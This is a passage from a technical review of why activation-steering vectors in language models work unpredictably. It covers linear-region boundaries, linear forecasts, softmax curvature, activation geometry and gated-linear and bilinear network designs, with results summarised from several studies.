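*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) proposed that the boundaries between linear regions, also called polytopes, reflect differences in meaning. Since neighbouring regions usually apply similar linear maps, a group of them could represent one concept. Boundaries would then be more common between concepts than within one.

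The test used InceptionV1, an image classifier. It measured the average density of boundaries between two images, which is the number of units whose states differ divided by the distance between the images' activations. The density was higher between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small but far too consistent to be due to chance. It grew in layers closer to the output and did not appear in an untrained network.

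Black and colleagues also grouped tokens in GPT-2 small by their on/off patterns alone. The groups often made sense. One in an early layer contained "http" and "https", and one in a later layer contained terms for groups of patients in medical trials. But single directions in the activations also mostly kept the same meaning across regions. If a direction means the same thing in many regions, a steering vector along it can push activations across their boundaries without a change in what the vector means.

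Their third test is the closest to steering. They multiplied an image's activation h by a growing factor, which is the same as adding multiples of h to it, and recorded when the predicted class changed. Boundaries were densest about halfway between the activation and zero, but many class changes happened at large factors, where boundaries were sparse. Black and colleagues had expected the changes where boundaries were dense. They suggest that a large activation can move a long way in later layers even if the network's linear map changes little. The top class can therefore change abruptly without a dense cluster of boundaries.

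Readers raised several objections when the work appeared online, including one about normalisation. They argued that if meaning depended on the exact region, rescaling an activation could move it into a region with another meaning, so training should favour meaningful directions instead. Black and colleagues agreed that the argument was reasonable, but replied that meaningful regions and meaningful directions can both exist, for example if every region is a cone, because rescaling an activation never moves it out of a cone.

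The same reader noted that every ReLU network has polytopes, including a random one, so their existence alone does not make them useful for interpretation. Similar inputs can also be expected to have similar activations and form sensible groups. A stronger test would take a direction with several meanings and check whether each meaning occupies its own stretch of that direction. Another reader asked how polytopes would help to combine concepts, such as a duck and a sunny day. Directions can be added, but Black and colleagues acknowledged that they had no equivalent for polytopes.

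### Do switching units cause the sharp changes?

The freezing experiment is the best evidence that crossing region boundaries makes behaviour change abruptly. A linear map keeps evenly spaced points on a line evenly spaced, so MLP blocks without an activation function could not create plateaus. Since the plateaus remained without normalisation and with attention frozen, they most likely come from the activation functions, whose gates open and close along the line. But the experiment froze the entire output of each MLP block, not just its gates, so the result doesn't show which units matter or how many.

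The number of boundary crossings explains sharp changes poorly, because many gates change sign for each sharp change. Untrained models did not have sharp changes, yet in Hanin and Rolnick's small ReLU networks, the number of regions along a line was about the same before and after training. If transformers are similar, training creates plateaus mainly by changing where boundaries lie and how their effects add up.

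The rise in density at the sharp change fits this account, but GPT-2's gates are smooth, so counting each one as on or off ignores how far it opened or closed. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) argues that units in MLP blocks with GELU do act as binary switches that route a signal. If so, the count leaves out less information than it seems to. Models with true ReLU units, such as Meta's OPT family, would avoid the problem.

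The density result is also only a correlation. Where the output moves from one prompt's value to the other's, the inputs to later blocks also change direction, which could switch many units that have little to do with the behaviour. One way to test for a causal effect, which none of these experiments tried, is to freeze only the gates that change near the sharp transition, let the signals through them vary, and compare the result with freezing the same number of gates that change elsewhere.

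## How much of the unpredictability of steering do region boundaries explain?

Region boundaries probably explain little of why some concepts steer better than others, because simple measurements that ignore gates already predict much of that difference. Boundaries may explain more of why the effect on a single prompt departs from a linear prediction as steering strength grows, but the most closely related experiments so far did not measure how much.

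Differences between prompts and forecast errors at larger α are separate problems. In the two-unit network at the start, the same vector can raise the output from one starting point and lower it from another without crossing a boundary. For small steps, a forecast from each prompt's own Jacobian is correct in both cases. Boundary crossings matter only when the forecast for a single prompt becomes inaccurate as α grows.

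### Testing first-order predictions

McCann compared first-order predictions with measured effects for ablation rather than steering. McCann replaced the output of one part of a model with its average over a dataset and measured the change in the loss, which is the penalty for giving the correct token a low probability. The predicted change was the gradient of the loss multiplied by the difference between the average output and the actual one. This is a linear forecast with v equal to that difference and α equal to 1.

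The forecast failed in both models. In the small bracket-reading transformer, McCann correlated predicted with measured effects across ten components in each of five training runs. The correlations ranged from −0.63 to 0.59, and three of the five were negative. In Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters, the correlation across its six blocks was 0.05. With only six data points, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.8. The sizes of the predicted effects are stronger evidence of failure, because they were 10 to 100 times too small.

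A second method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient at 32 points on the line between the actual and the average output. Its correlation with the measured effects was 0.98 in Pythia-70m and above 0.9995 in the small model. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, adding up the slopes along a line always gives the total change. In the two-unit network, the slope is 2 for one step and −1 for the next two, which adds up to the true change of 0. But getting those slopes requires running the network all along the line, so the high correlation doesn't show that the method can forecast the effect. McCann therefore treats the agreement as a check on the arithmetic.

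McCann blames the failure of the first-order forecast on small, noisy gradients near a minimum of the loss, and not on gates. The same thing would happen with steering. Adding a fixed vector to every token's activation is equivalent to changing a bias, and at a minimum the loss has zero slope with respect to every bias. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove a matching result for their simplified model, which has no gates. For small α, the average loss on the training data rises by

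½ × (variance of the change in token scores per unit of α) × α².

The loss has no linear term in α, so a linear forecast predicts no change in loss at any strength. The same group steered eleven real models, measured the loss on a million tokens of web text, and found a U-shaped curve around α = 0. A poor forecast of the loss is therefore weak evidence about region boundaries. Token scores are better to forecast, because training does not push their slopes towards zero.

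Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, apply the linear forecast to steering. They note that the forecast is exact inside a ReLU region and call its error "empirically negligible" at small α. Their experiments tested whether v and v plus a random perpendicular vector have the same effect, rather than measuring the forecast's error. They steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B at strengths up to 3 and scored the text for five traits, such as formality and politeness. With ten random vectors per trait, the average difference was between 0.06 and 0.19 standard deviations, which they count as negligible.

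The linear forecast predicts this if the Jacobian maps the random vector to nearly zero. But an activation plateau, where a random perturbation has little effect, would give the same result, and so would two equally curved responses. Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared difference-of-means vectors with vectors along the direction of greatest variation. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors were 123° apart, but their effects differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. This could mean that many vectors work equally well, or that neither vector changed the scores much. Neither this work nor McCann's shows how the forecast's error grows with α.

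### An exact linear map for one input

A language model with smooth gates has no linear regions, but it can still have an exact linear map for a single input. In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden (2025) wrote each step of a transformer as the input multiplied by a matrix that depends on it. Golden ran the model once, froze those matrices at the values they took, and combined them into one matrix per input token. For Qwen 3 14B, the combined matrices reproduced the model's output vector with a relative error below 10⁻¹³.

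This precision does not carry over to a steered input. Take f(x) = x², written as x·x. Freezing the first factor at x = 3 gives the map 3x, which correctly returns 9 at x = 3. At x = 4 the frozen map gives 12, but the true value is 16. The linear forecast, which uses the slope of 6 at x = 3, gives 9 + 6 = 15. The frozen map is therefore exact at its own input but less accurate than the linear forecast at nearby inputs.

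In a ReLU network without biases, the frozen map and the Jacobian are the same matrix, which is constant throughout the region. With swish they differ. At z = −2 the gate is 0.12, so the frozen map gives the output a slope of 0.12. The true slope is −0.09, so the frozen map predicts the wrong direction even for a tiny step.

Golden describes the model as "pointwise linear" and says that the linear map at one point is very different from the map a short distance away. He considers this a minor limitation because prompts contain only real tokens, so the model never receives the inputs in between. Steering does move activations to such in-between points, since h + αv is usually not an activation that any text produces.

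Golden also steered with these maps. He computed one for the phrase "The Golden Gate", applied it to the embeddings of the unrelated prompt "Here is a painting of the", and mixed the result into a layer's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued the prompt with a description of the Golden Gate Bridge. In three such pilot examples, the map carried a concept over to a new prompt, but Golden did not use it to predict how the model would respond to that prompt.

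### Softmax bends probabilities without any gates

Part of the apparent unpredictability comes from measuring probabilities. In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' model, each step of 1 in α raises the score of token z by a fixed amount, M(z). For a difference-of-means vector, M(z) is the average log-probability of z after prompts with the concept, minus the same average after prompts without it. (A constant that is the same for all tokens drops out.) The softmax then gives

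p_α(z) = p(z)·e^(αM(z)) / (the sum of the same expression over all tokens),

and the slope of this probability in α is

p_α(z) × (M(z) − the average of M under the current probabilities).

Steering moves probability towards tokens with high M, so the average M keeps rising. A token gains probability while its M is above the average and loses probability once the average passes it. Tokens with the highest M therefore always gain, those with the lowest always lose, and the probability of every other token peaks exactly once.

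The table shows three tokens with M = 2, 1 and 0. The last column extends the middle token's initial slope of 0.3 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.15.

| α | Probability, M = 2 | Probability, M = 1 | Probability, M = 0 | Linear forecast for M = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.75 |

At α = 3, the forecast for the middle token is almost six times too high, even though no unit has switched and every score is exactly linear in α. In the theory, the peaks also depend on the probabilities before steering, so the best strength varies between prompts even in this very simple model.

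The total probability of the target concept's tokens follows an S-shaped curve, which can look like a threshold. If steering raises these tokens' score advantage by 5 per unit of α, their total probability goes from 10% to 90% while α increases by 0.88.

In the eleven real models, most tokens related to the concept did rise and then fall. To measure the concept itself, the team sampled 32 replies to each of 12 prompts at every strength and had a second model judge whether the concept was present. The share of replies with the concept mostly followed an S-curve, except at layers and strengths where punctuation became the most likely token. These results fit the softmax explanation but don't isolate the softmax's effect, because steering middle layers could also change the gates and attention in all later layers.

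Softmax can't explain every failure. It doesn't affect the difference between two tokens' scores, and in this model steering changes that difference by the same amount for every prompt. Yet experiments that measure score differences find large variation between prompts.

### Training examples that point in different directions

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured such differences in Llama 2 7B Chat. They used 36 sets of two-choice questions, each set covering one behaviour, such as accepting a change to the model's goals. For each behaviour they computed a difference-of-means vector from 250 examples, added it at layer 13 with α = 1, and tested it on 500 other questions. They recorded the score of the answer matching the behaviour minus the score of the other answer.

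Steering raised this difference on average but lowered it for about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% for some behaviours to 50% for others.

A fixed linear readout could not produce these results. If the matching answer is A for half of the questions and B for the rest, a vector v that always raised A relative to B by the same amount would help on one half and hurt on the other, whatever the behaviour. A share as low as 3% means that the layers after layer 13 respond to the same vector differently depending on the question. Part of that response comes from gates and part from attention, which has to connect the behaviour to the right letter. But the response may already differ between questions at very small α, in which case steering can go the wrong way without crossing any boundary.

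Braun and colleagues explain the variation between behaviours by directional agreement. Each training example gives a difference between two activations, one with the answer that matches the behaviour and one with the other answer, and v is the average of these differences. Directional agreement is the cosine similarity between v and the individual differences. If half of the differences are (1, 1) and half are (1, −1), the average is (1, 0) and the cosine is 0.71. If they are (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1), the average is (0.1, 0) and the cosine is 0.10, so v is nearly perpendicular to every individual difference. Behaviours with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering had the opposite effect.

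A second measure, which worked similarly, projects the activations onto the line through the two averages and divides the gap between the averages by the typical spread around them. If both groups are normally distributed, a cut-off halfway between the averages misplaces about 2% of the examples when the ratio is 4 and 31% when it is 1. Behaviours with better separation were easier to steer.

Too little training data does not seem to be the cause. Vectors computed from 200 to 500 examples hardly changed with a new sample, with cosine similarities above 0.99. Changing the format of the training prompts changed the vectors' direction far more. Vectors for the same behaviour from seven formats had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but they steered about equally well. A behaviour that was hard to steer with one format was usually hard to steer with the others.

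In his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) concludes that adding a single vector is too simple an operation for behaviours that the model represents nonlinearly. His evidence is a correlation in one model, and he and his colleagues allow in their paper that the training examples may instead fail to isolate the behaviour. Either way, directional agreement uses only activations at layer 13 and contains no information about gates in later layers. If it predicts which behaviours steer well, boundary crossings after layer 13 are unlikely to be the main reason that some behaviours steer better than others.

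Within a behaviour, all 500 test questions share one vector and one directional agreement value, so that value cannot predict which questions will move the wrong way. The linear forecast could, because one backward pass per question gives the slope of the score difference along v, and the sign of that slope predicts the direction of the change. If the predicted signs matched the measured ones, boundaries crossed by the step could not be the reason some questions move the wrong way.

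### Curved activation geometry

If real activations lie on a curved surface, a straight step can leave it. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) tested for this curvature in *Curveball Steering* using autoencoders, networks that compress activations to a few coordinates and reconstruct them. For 500 random pairs of activations per concept, they divided the length of the shortest path along the learned surface by the straight-line distance. This ratio would be 1 in flat space. Many of the ratios were well above 1, and their distribution differed between concepts such as power-seeking and wealth-seeking.

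The ratio depends on more than curvature. The team measures the straight-line distance in the compressed coordinates, so unless they corrected for scale, an autoencoder that doubled all distances would give a ratio of 2 even on a flat surface. Their method also lengthens paths where several autoencoders disagree, which happens where data are sparse.

They then built a steering method that follows the curve. It maps each activation to curved coordinates built from second- or third-degree polynomials, adds a vector there, and maps the result back. The resulting change in h has a different direction and length for each starting point.

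The results on Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3.5-mini were mixed. In two-choice questions, the curved method beat ordinary steering in 7 of 8 comparisons. For power-seeking in Llama, for example, it raised the probability of the matching answer by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for ordinary steering. In open-ended writing, which a judge model scored for traits such as humour and rudeness, the curved method won 3 of 8 comparisons, tied 1 and lost 4. In Llama, it raised the rudeness score by 26 points out of 100, while ordinary steering raised it by 86.

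Some of the wins came against a weak baseline. In Phi, straight vectors changed the two-choice answers by at most 2.9 points, although they raised the trait scores there by 61 to 90 points. This suggests a problem with the two-choice format or its vectors as much as with straight vectors in general.

Raval and colleagues also ran a simulation without a language model. They placed two groups of points on a sphere inside a 512-dimensional space and tried to move points from one group towards the other. With low curvature, both methods did about equally well. With high curvature, straight steps left the surface, and more so at higher strengths. So steering can miss its target even without gates, though the simulation measured distance rather than behaviour.

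In a real model, curvature and region boundaries are related. Paths in a ReLU network bend only at region boundaries, so curvature at one layer comes partly from the gates in earlier layers. Leaving the curved surface matters only because later layers respond differently there, possibly through their own gates. Curved geometry therefore partly describes what gates do, so evidence for it isn't evidence against gates as an explanation.

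### Changes in length

Adding αv turns an activation by an angle that depends on its length. If v has length 1, h has length r, and c is the cosine of the angle between them, then the cosine after steering is

γ = (rc + α) / √(r² + 2αrc + α²).

Suppose v is perpendicular to h and α = 10. Steering turns an activation of length 10 by 45°, giving γ = 0.71, but turns one of length 20 by only 27°, giving γ = 0.45. Later layers respond mainly to this angle because of normalisation, so the same α steers different tokens by different amounts.

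*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* separates angle from length in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. One of its six methods turns every token's activation to the same γ and then multiplies its original length by a factor β. At γ = 0.7, increasing the length by 20% gave the lowest perplexity in every test. Modest increases in length cut perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8 and changed the steering effect little. Ordinary addition requires an α of about 0.98r to bring a perpendicular activation to γ = 0.7, which makes the activation 40% longer.

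Gates in the next layer cannot cause this benefit, because after normalisation the next attention layer receives the same input whatever β is. The difference appears only once that layer has added its output to the residual stream, and the gates in later blocks may then change too.

The comparison explains damage to the text better than it explains failures to steer. It also shows that α is a poor measure of steering strength, so a study of region boundaries that pools tokens at the same α would mix small rotations with large ones.

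### Whether the output layer can read the concept

The most successful simple predictor of steering success is whether the model's output layer could already decode the concept from the activation. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) measures this with the logit lens, which applies a model's final normalisation and output matrix to an activation from an earlier layer. This gives the token the model would predict if it skipped the remaining layers, and the measure is the share of prompts for which that token is correct.

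Billa tested 24 concepts in five models, using sets of prompts with two possible one-token answers each. Across the concepts, the highest accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. Part of this correlation comes from concepts with near-zero accuracy, which also have almost no steering effect. Without the concepts whose accuracy was below 0.1, the correlation stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in three models but fell to between 0.50 and 0.52 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B. For a more varied group of tasks, with different formats and numbers of answers, the correlation was only 0.18 and not statistically significant.

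The measure also helped to choose a layer. In Gemma-2-2B, it picked the best or nearly the best layer for four of five tasks. For the fifth, geography, the layer it picked gave 0.1% of the best possible effect. Steering at layer 22 shifted the continuation of "Big Ben is located in" towards "the heart of Paris, France", while steering at the middle layer did nothing. The presence of a concept in an activation is not enough for steering to work, since a trained classifier could identify the concept at every layer with over 93% accuracy, but steering in early layers had no effect.

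The logit lens skips the remaining layers, so it ignores all their gates. Its success suggests that these gates have little influence on which of the 24 concepts steer well. Accuracy in Qwen-1.5B also predicted steering effects in Llama-8B, with a correlation of 0.85, although the two models have different weights and therefore different boundaries.

However, the predictor's best layers in Gemma-2-2B were all among the last five of 26, where few gates remain for a steering vector to switch and boundary crossings should therefore matter least. Billa's main tests also cover only single tokens, whereas steering for traits such as sycophancy or refusal usually happens in middle layers and affects whole replies.

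High sensitivity to small changes did not indicate that steering would work well. Billa added random vectors with 1% of the activation's length and measured how far the output moved. Across the five original tasks, layers that amplified these vectors more had weaker steering effects, with a correlation of −0.71. Sensitivity generally fell and steering improved in deeper layers, so depth may account for much of this correlation. A large Jacobian means the output can react strongly to a change, but the reaction may not be in the intended direction.

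### Steering with the gates held still

To separate these causes, one could steer a model while holding its gates at their unsteered values. The experiment would have four steps:

1. Run each prompt without steering and record every gate.
2. Add αv at many strengths, including very small ones, and record the difference between two tokens' scores.
3. Repeat the runs with every gate fixed at its recorded value, but let attention and normalisation respond as usual.
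4. Compare both curves with the linear forecast.

Scores are better than probabilities here because they don't include the effect of the softmax at the output. Suppose the linear forecast for steering at some strength is that a score will rise by 8, but it rises by only 2. If it rises by 7 when the gates are held fixed, changes in the gates account for 5 of the 6 missing points, and attention and normalisation account for the other one. If it rises by 3 with the gates fixed, changes in the gates account for only one of the 6.

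These shares can depend on the order in which we let the parts change, because a change in attention can switch gates. A second set of runs should therefore hold attention and normalisation fixed and let only the gates change. If the gates' share is similar in both sets of runs, the attribution is fairly reliable.

| Result as α grows | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| With fixed gates the scores follow the forecast; in ordinary steering they don't | Gates switching along the way |
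| Both curves leave the forecast together | Attention or normalisation |
| Scores follow the forecast but probabilities do not | Softmax |
| The forecast is right for each prompt, but its sign varies between prompts | One fixed vector does not suit all starting points |

A model with true ReLU units would give the clearest answer. In a SwiGLU model, fixing a gate also changes the slope at α = 0, as in the example of swish at z = −2, so the two curves would separate immediately for a reason unrelated to switching. Replacing each swish with its tangent at the unsteered activation avoids this, because it keeps the slope and removes only the bend. The product inside each SwiGLU unit would still be nonlinear, and measuring its effect would need a separate run.

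None of the steering studies above ran this comparison. Golden's method already freezes gates, attention and normalisation, but he used it to reconstruct unsteered outputs. The freezing experiment on GPT-2 Large came closer, but it held whole MLP outputs fixed, not just the gates.

Random vectors of the same length would make a useful control. If holding the gates fixed removed as much error for random vectors as for steering vectors, switching would be a general effect of large steps. If it removed much more error for steering vectors, the units that switch would be ones that respond to the concept, and changing their weights or the direction of v might make steering more predictable.

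## What happens when the gate is separated from the linear path?

In a ReLU network, a steering vector v can change both the signals and the gates, because each unit computes both from the same weights. Gated-linear networks use separate weights for the two, so an experimenter can steer the signals and leave every gate unchanged. The effect of v is then exactly linear at any strength. Steering the gates is riskier, because the output jumps if a gate opens while its unit holds a large signal. Researchers have tested these networks mainly on small image tasks. Some versions match ReLU networks on those tasks, but the version whose gates are easiest to predict usually performs worse.

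### One weight vector or two

A ReLU unit's weight vector w has two jobs: it decides whether the unit is on, and it determines what the unit passes on. Fiat, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Decoupling Gating from Linearity*, saw no strong theoretical reason to combine these jobs and gave each its own vector. Their gated linear unit, or GaLU, computes

GaLU(h) = 1[u·h ≥ 0] (w·h),

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Setting u = w gives a ReLU unit, so a GaLU network can compute anything that a ReLU network of the same size can.

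Gradient descent does not train the gates, because a very small change in u usually switches no gate and so the gradient with respect to u is zero. Fiat and colleagues drew each u at random and trained only the signal weights. They wanted a simplified model of ReLU networks for proving theorems, and they do not recommend GaLU for practical use.

Like GaLU, SwiGLU uses separate weight matrices for gate and value, as Tajima, Inoue and colleagues (2025) note in *Masked Gated Linear Unit*. But an open GaLU unit is linear, while an open SwiGLU unit is roughly a product of two linear functions.

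### Gates from a second network

In *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020) extended the idea to many layers with the deep gated network. It has two networks of the same shape, a gating network and a signal network, each with its own weights. The gating network is an ordinary ReLU network, and each of its units sets the gate of the matching unit in the signal network.

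The deep linearly gated network also removes the ReLUs from the gating network. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2021), in *Disentangling Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units Using Duality*, introduced it as a version that is easier to interpret. Leaving out biases, the pre-activations that set the gates in layer ℓ are

z_ℓ = W_ℓ ⋯ W₂W₁h,

and the output is

y = U_L G_(L−1) U_(L−1) ⋯ G₁U₁h.

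The W matrices hold the gating weights and the U matrices hold the signal weights. Each G again holds one layer's gates, and a gate is open when its gating pre-activation is at least zero.

In *Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yadav, Ramaswamy and Lakshminarayanan (2024) treat such a network as a sum over paths. A path goes through one unit in each hidden layer and contributes to the output only if all the gates along it are open. A network with five hidden layers of 16 units each has 16⁵ paths, or about a million. In a linearly gated network, every gate, even in the last layer, is open on one side of a hyperplane in the input space. Each path is therefore active on an intersection of half-spaces, one for each hidden layer.

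Such an intersection is convex, so a steering line can enter and leave it at most once. In a ReLU network, however, a path can be active in several separate regions. Yadav and colleagues give a one-input example where a path is active when the input is between 0.5 and 1.5, and again between 2.5 and 3.5.

### Steering only the signals

Suppose we add αv to the h in the formula for y but give the gating network the original h. No gate changes, so the output changes by

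α U_L G_(L−1) U_(L−1) ⋯ G₁U₁v

at every strength. This also holds for a GaLU layer and for a deep gated network, because their signal paths are linear once the gates are set.

The calculation still needs the input, because h determines the gates. One unsteered run per prompt is enough to find them, and the calculation then applies to every α.

For the effect to stay linear, the two paths have to stay separate all the way to the output. Suppose a transformer had GaLU units in its MLP blocks and both paths read the residual stream. Adding αv to one block's signal input would change that block's output linearly, but the change would then enter the stream and reach the gates of every later block.

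### Steering the gates

If we add αv to the input of a linearly gated network's gating path, the gating pre-activations in layer ℓ become z_ℓ + αW_ℓ⋯W₁v. Unit i in that layer switches at

α = −(entry i of z_ℓ) / (entry i of W_ℓ⋯W₁v).

When the gate is separated from the linear path, this division is right for every layer, because earlier gates don't affect the gating pre-activations. In a ReLU network, it is reliable beyond the first layer only until a unit in an earlier layer switches.

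In the earlier example, the fourth unit computed z₄ = r₁ − 4r₂ + 2r₃ − 2.5 from the outputs of three ReLU units, and it turned on at α = 1.5 and off again at α = 2.5. A linearly gated network computes z₄ from the three pre-activations instead, which are 1 + α, −1 + 0.5α and 0.5 − 0.5α. This gives z₄ = 3.5 − 2α, so the fourth gate starts open, closes at α = 1.75 and stays closed.

Each gate switches at most once along a steering line, so the line crosses at most as many boundaries as there are units. For four layers of 16 units, that limit is 64, compared with a worst-case bound of 83,521 for a ReLU network of the same size.

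The denominators depend only on the weights and v, so we can compute them once and use them for every prompt, but the numerators and the signals also depend on the input. To find the full effect, we sort the switching strengths, flip the gates in that order, and run the signal path once for each interval between switches. Within each interval, the output is linear in α if v enters both paths and constant if v enters only the gating path.

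A deep gated network lacks this advantage. Its gating network is a ReLU network, so its boundaries bend, and finding them requires the region-by-region procedure described earlier.

### A jump instead of a kink

A ReLU unit's signal is always zero when the unit switches, but a GaLU unit switches where u·h = 0, and its signal, w·h, can have any value there.

In this example, h = (−1, 3), v = (1, 0), u = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), and we add αv to the input of both paths. The gating pre-activation is α − 1 and the signal is 2 + α, so the gate opens at α = 1, when the signal is 3. The table compares this unit with a ReLU unit whose weight vector is u. The last column uses a smooth gate, 1/(1 + e^(−10z)), instead of the hard one, where z is the gating pre-activation.

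| α | ReLU unit | GaLU unit, hard gate | GaLU unit, soft gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 1.42 |
| 1.01 | 0.01 | 3.01 | 1.58 |
| 1.2 | 0.20 | 3.20 | 2.82 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 4.00 |

Both hard-gated units have a slope of 1 after switching, so they differ only by the jump of 3. A linear forecast from α = 0 predicts zero for both. After the switch, the forecast's error grows gradually from zero for the ReLU unit but starts at 3 for the GaLU unit. The error jumps in much the same way when a mixture-of-experts model swaps one expert for another. If we steer only the gating path, the output jumps from 0 to 2 and stays there. If we steer only the signal path, the gate stays closed and v has no effect at any strength, so the linear forecast is exact.

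For one layer of GaLU units with output weights aᵢ, the error of the linear forecast is the sum of

±aᵢ wᵢ·(h + αv)

over the units that have switched, with a plus for those that turned on and a minus for those that turned off. Setting uᵢ = wᵢ gives the ReLU error formula.

Yadav and colleagues also built a version in which the input reaches only the gates, while the signal path receives a fixed vector of ones. With hard gates, the output is constant within each region and jumps only at the boundaries. Its slope with respect to the input is zero within each region, so the linear forecast of any steering vector's effect is also zero. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this version was 72.2% accurate, compared with 73.2% when the signal path also received the image. A network can therefore do its task about equally well even when linear forecasts from its input give no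 information about the effect of steering.

### Trained versions often use soft gates

A hard gate gives its own weights no gradient, so learning the gates by gradient descent requires a smoother substitute. When Lakshminarayanan and Singh trained the gating and signal networks together, they used the smooth gate from the table, with the same steepness of 10. They used hard gates when the gating network was fixed, either at random values or after separate training.

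The soft gate replaces the jump with a steep rise. The gate opens from 10% to 90% as the gating pre-activation rises from −0.22 to 0.22, and over that range the example's output climbs from 0.28 to 2.90. The switching strength is now at the middle of the rise. This unit can have a large signal at that point, unlike swish, which multiplies z by a gate computed from the same z. If v is added only to the signals, its effect is still exactly linear, because the gates never receive v. Replacing the soft gates with hard ones after training would bring the jumps back.

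### Accuracy compared with ReLU networks

Fiat and colleagues tested GaLU networks with one hidden layer and random gates. ReLU networks did slightly better on MNIST, on a similar set of clothing images, and on points that a flat boundary can separate. Both kinds of network failed completely at parity, which means deciding whether a list of 100 numbers has an even or odd number of −1s. When the networks had too few units to memorise random data, a GaLU network needed about twice as many units to match a ReLU network.

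Deep versions with learned gates can do much better. Lakshminarayanan, Singh and Rajkumar (2022), in *Explicitising the Implicit Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks via Duality*, compared them on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for two standard image networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-110. In the linearly gated versions shown here, the signal path receives only ones.

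| Network and dataset | ReLU | Deep gated | Deep linearly gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.6 | 93.5 | 87.0 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 87.9 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 73.4 | – | 61.5 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 72.7 | – | 62.5 |

Separating the gates from the signals thus has almost no effect on CIFAR-10 accuracy. Making the gating path linear lowers accuracy by 6 to 7 points there and by 10 to 12 on the harder dataset. Yadav and colleagues found somewhat smaller drops of 5 and 6 points for ResNet-110. In their small five-layer network, the linearly gated version scored slightly higher than ReLU, at 73.2% against 72.2%, while a network with no gates reached only 40.8%.

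Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy by adding max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values. With it, the linearly gated VGG-16 reached 92.1% on CIFAR-10 and 69.1% on CIFAR-100. But taking a maximum is nonlinear, so a single division no longer gives the steering strength at which each unit switches.

### How much can steering the signals achieve?

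Steering only the signals is the most predictable option, but the gates seem to hold most of what these networks learn. Lakshminarayanan and Singh took a convolutional network that was 80.3% accurate on CIFAR-10, froze its gates, and trained new signal weights from scratch. The resulting network was 79.7% accurate. With random gates, the same procedure gave 67.1%.

In *The Sign Code*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance in ordinary image classifiers. They split each unit's output into its sign and its size. Flipping a random 20% of the signs in every layer reduced accuracy to about chance. In a second test, they replaced every size with a random number and restored the original signs at each layer. An 18-layer ResNet still classified 93% to 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Plain feedforward networks trained on photographs of house numbers lost 32 to 36 percentage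 points of accuracy with ReLU, GELU or swish, and about 2 with the S-shaped tanh.

These results suggest that small changes to the signals may have little effect, but they do not rule out steering through the signal path. Random changes to many units partly cancel, while a steering vector shifts the output in one direction. In a gated-linear network, that shift grows in proportion to α unless the signal path maps v to zero.

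The sign-flipping result can be reconciled with activation plateaus, where a rotation that probably switches many of a layer's units hardly changes the output, because the two interventions switch different units. A random flip can turn an output of 5 into −5, while a small steering step switches units that were already close to zero, so their outputs change little. In a GaLU unit, a gate near its threshold may control a large signal, so even a small step could change the unit's output a lot. A steering vector that reaches the gates could therefore disrupt a gated-linear network more than a ReLU network in which it switches the same number of units.

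### Language models and the theory of learning

No published language model appears to use GaLU units, deep gated networks or deep linearly gated networks, and Göring and colleagues leave language modelling to future work. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) describes a loosely related design, in which a small classifier uses each token's activation to route it through either the full MLP block or a linear map that replaces the block. For tokens on the linear route, the output changes linearly with the input until steering switches the token to the full MLP. The output then jumps by the difference between the two routes' outputs.

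Gated linear networks can also help explain how ReLU networks learn. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) uses gated deep linear networks, whose gates are supplied with each training example instead of computed by a gating path. For any ReLU network and task, copying the ReLU gates gives a gated linear network with the same outputs throughout training. Jarvis and colleagues look for versions with few distinct gate patterns, because their learning equations can be simple enough to solve exactly. In a task with four data points, they compared two such networks, one with two pathways and one with four, and the ReLU network learned at the pace of the faster one. The theory helps explain which gates training produces, but it doesn't predict the effect of steering, because it assigns gates only to examples in the dataset, and h + αv is generally not one of them.

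## What does a bilinear layer's weight tensor say about steering?

A bilinear layer has no gates that switch on or off, so its output is an exact quadratic function of steering strength. We can compute one part of this quadratic from the weights and the steering vector, without a prompt. The rest also depends on the activation, but only through multiplication by a fixed matrix. This holds for a single layer, but stacked layers give polynomials of very high degree, and the normalisation and softmax attention in ordinary transformers are not polynomials. Nobody appears to have published a steering experiment on a bilinear language model. The closest test added patterns to the input of a small image classifier.

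### The effect of adding a vector

A bilinear layer computes

B(x) = D(Lx ⊙ Rx),

which is SwiGLU without the swish. Replacing x with h + αv and multiplying out gives

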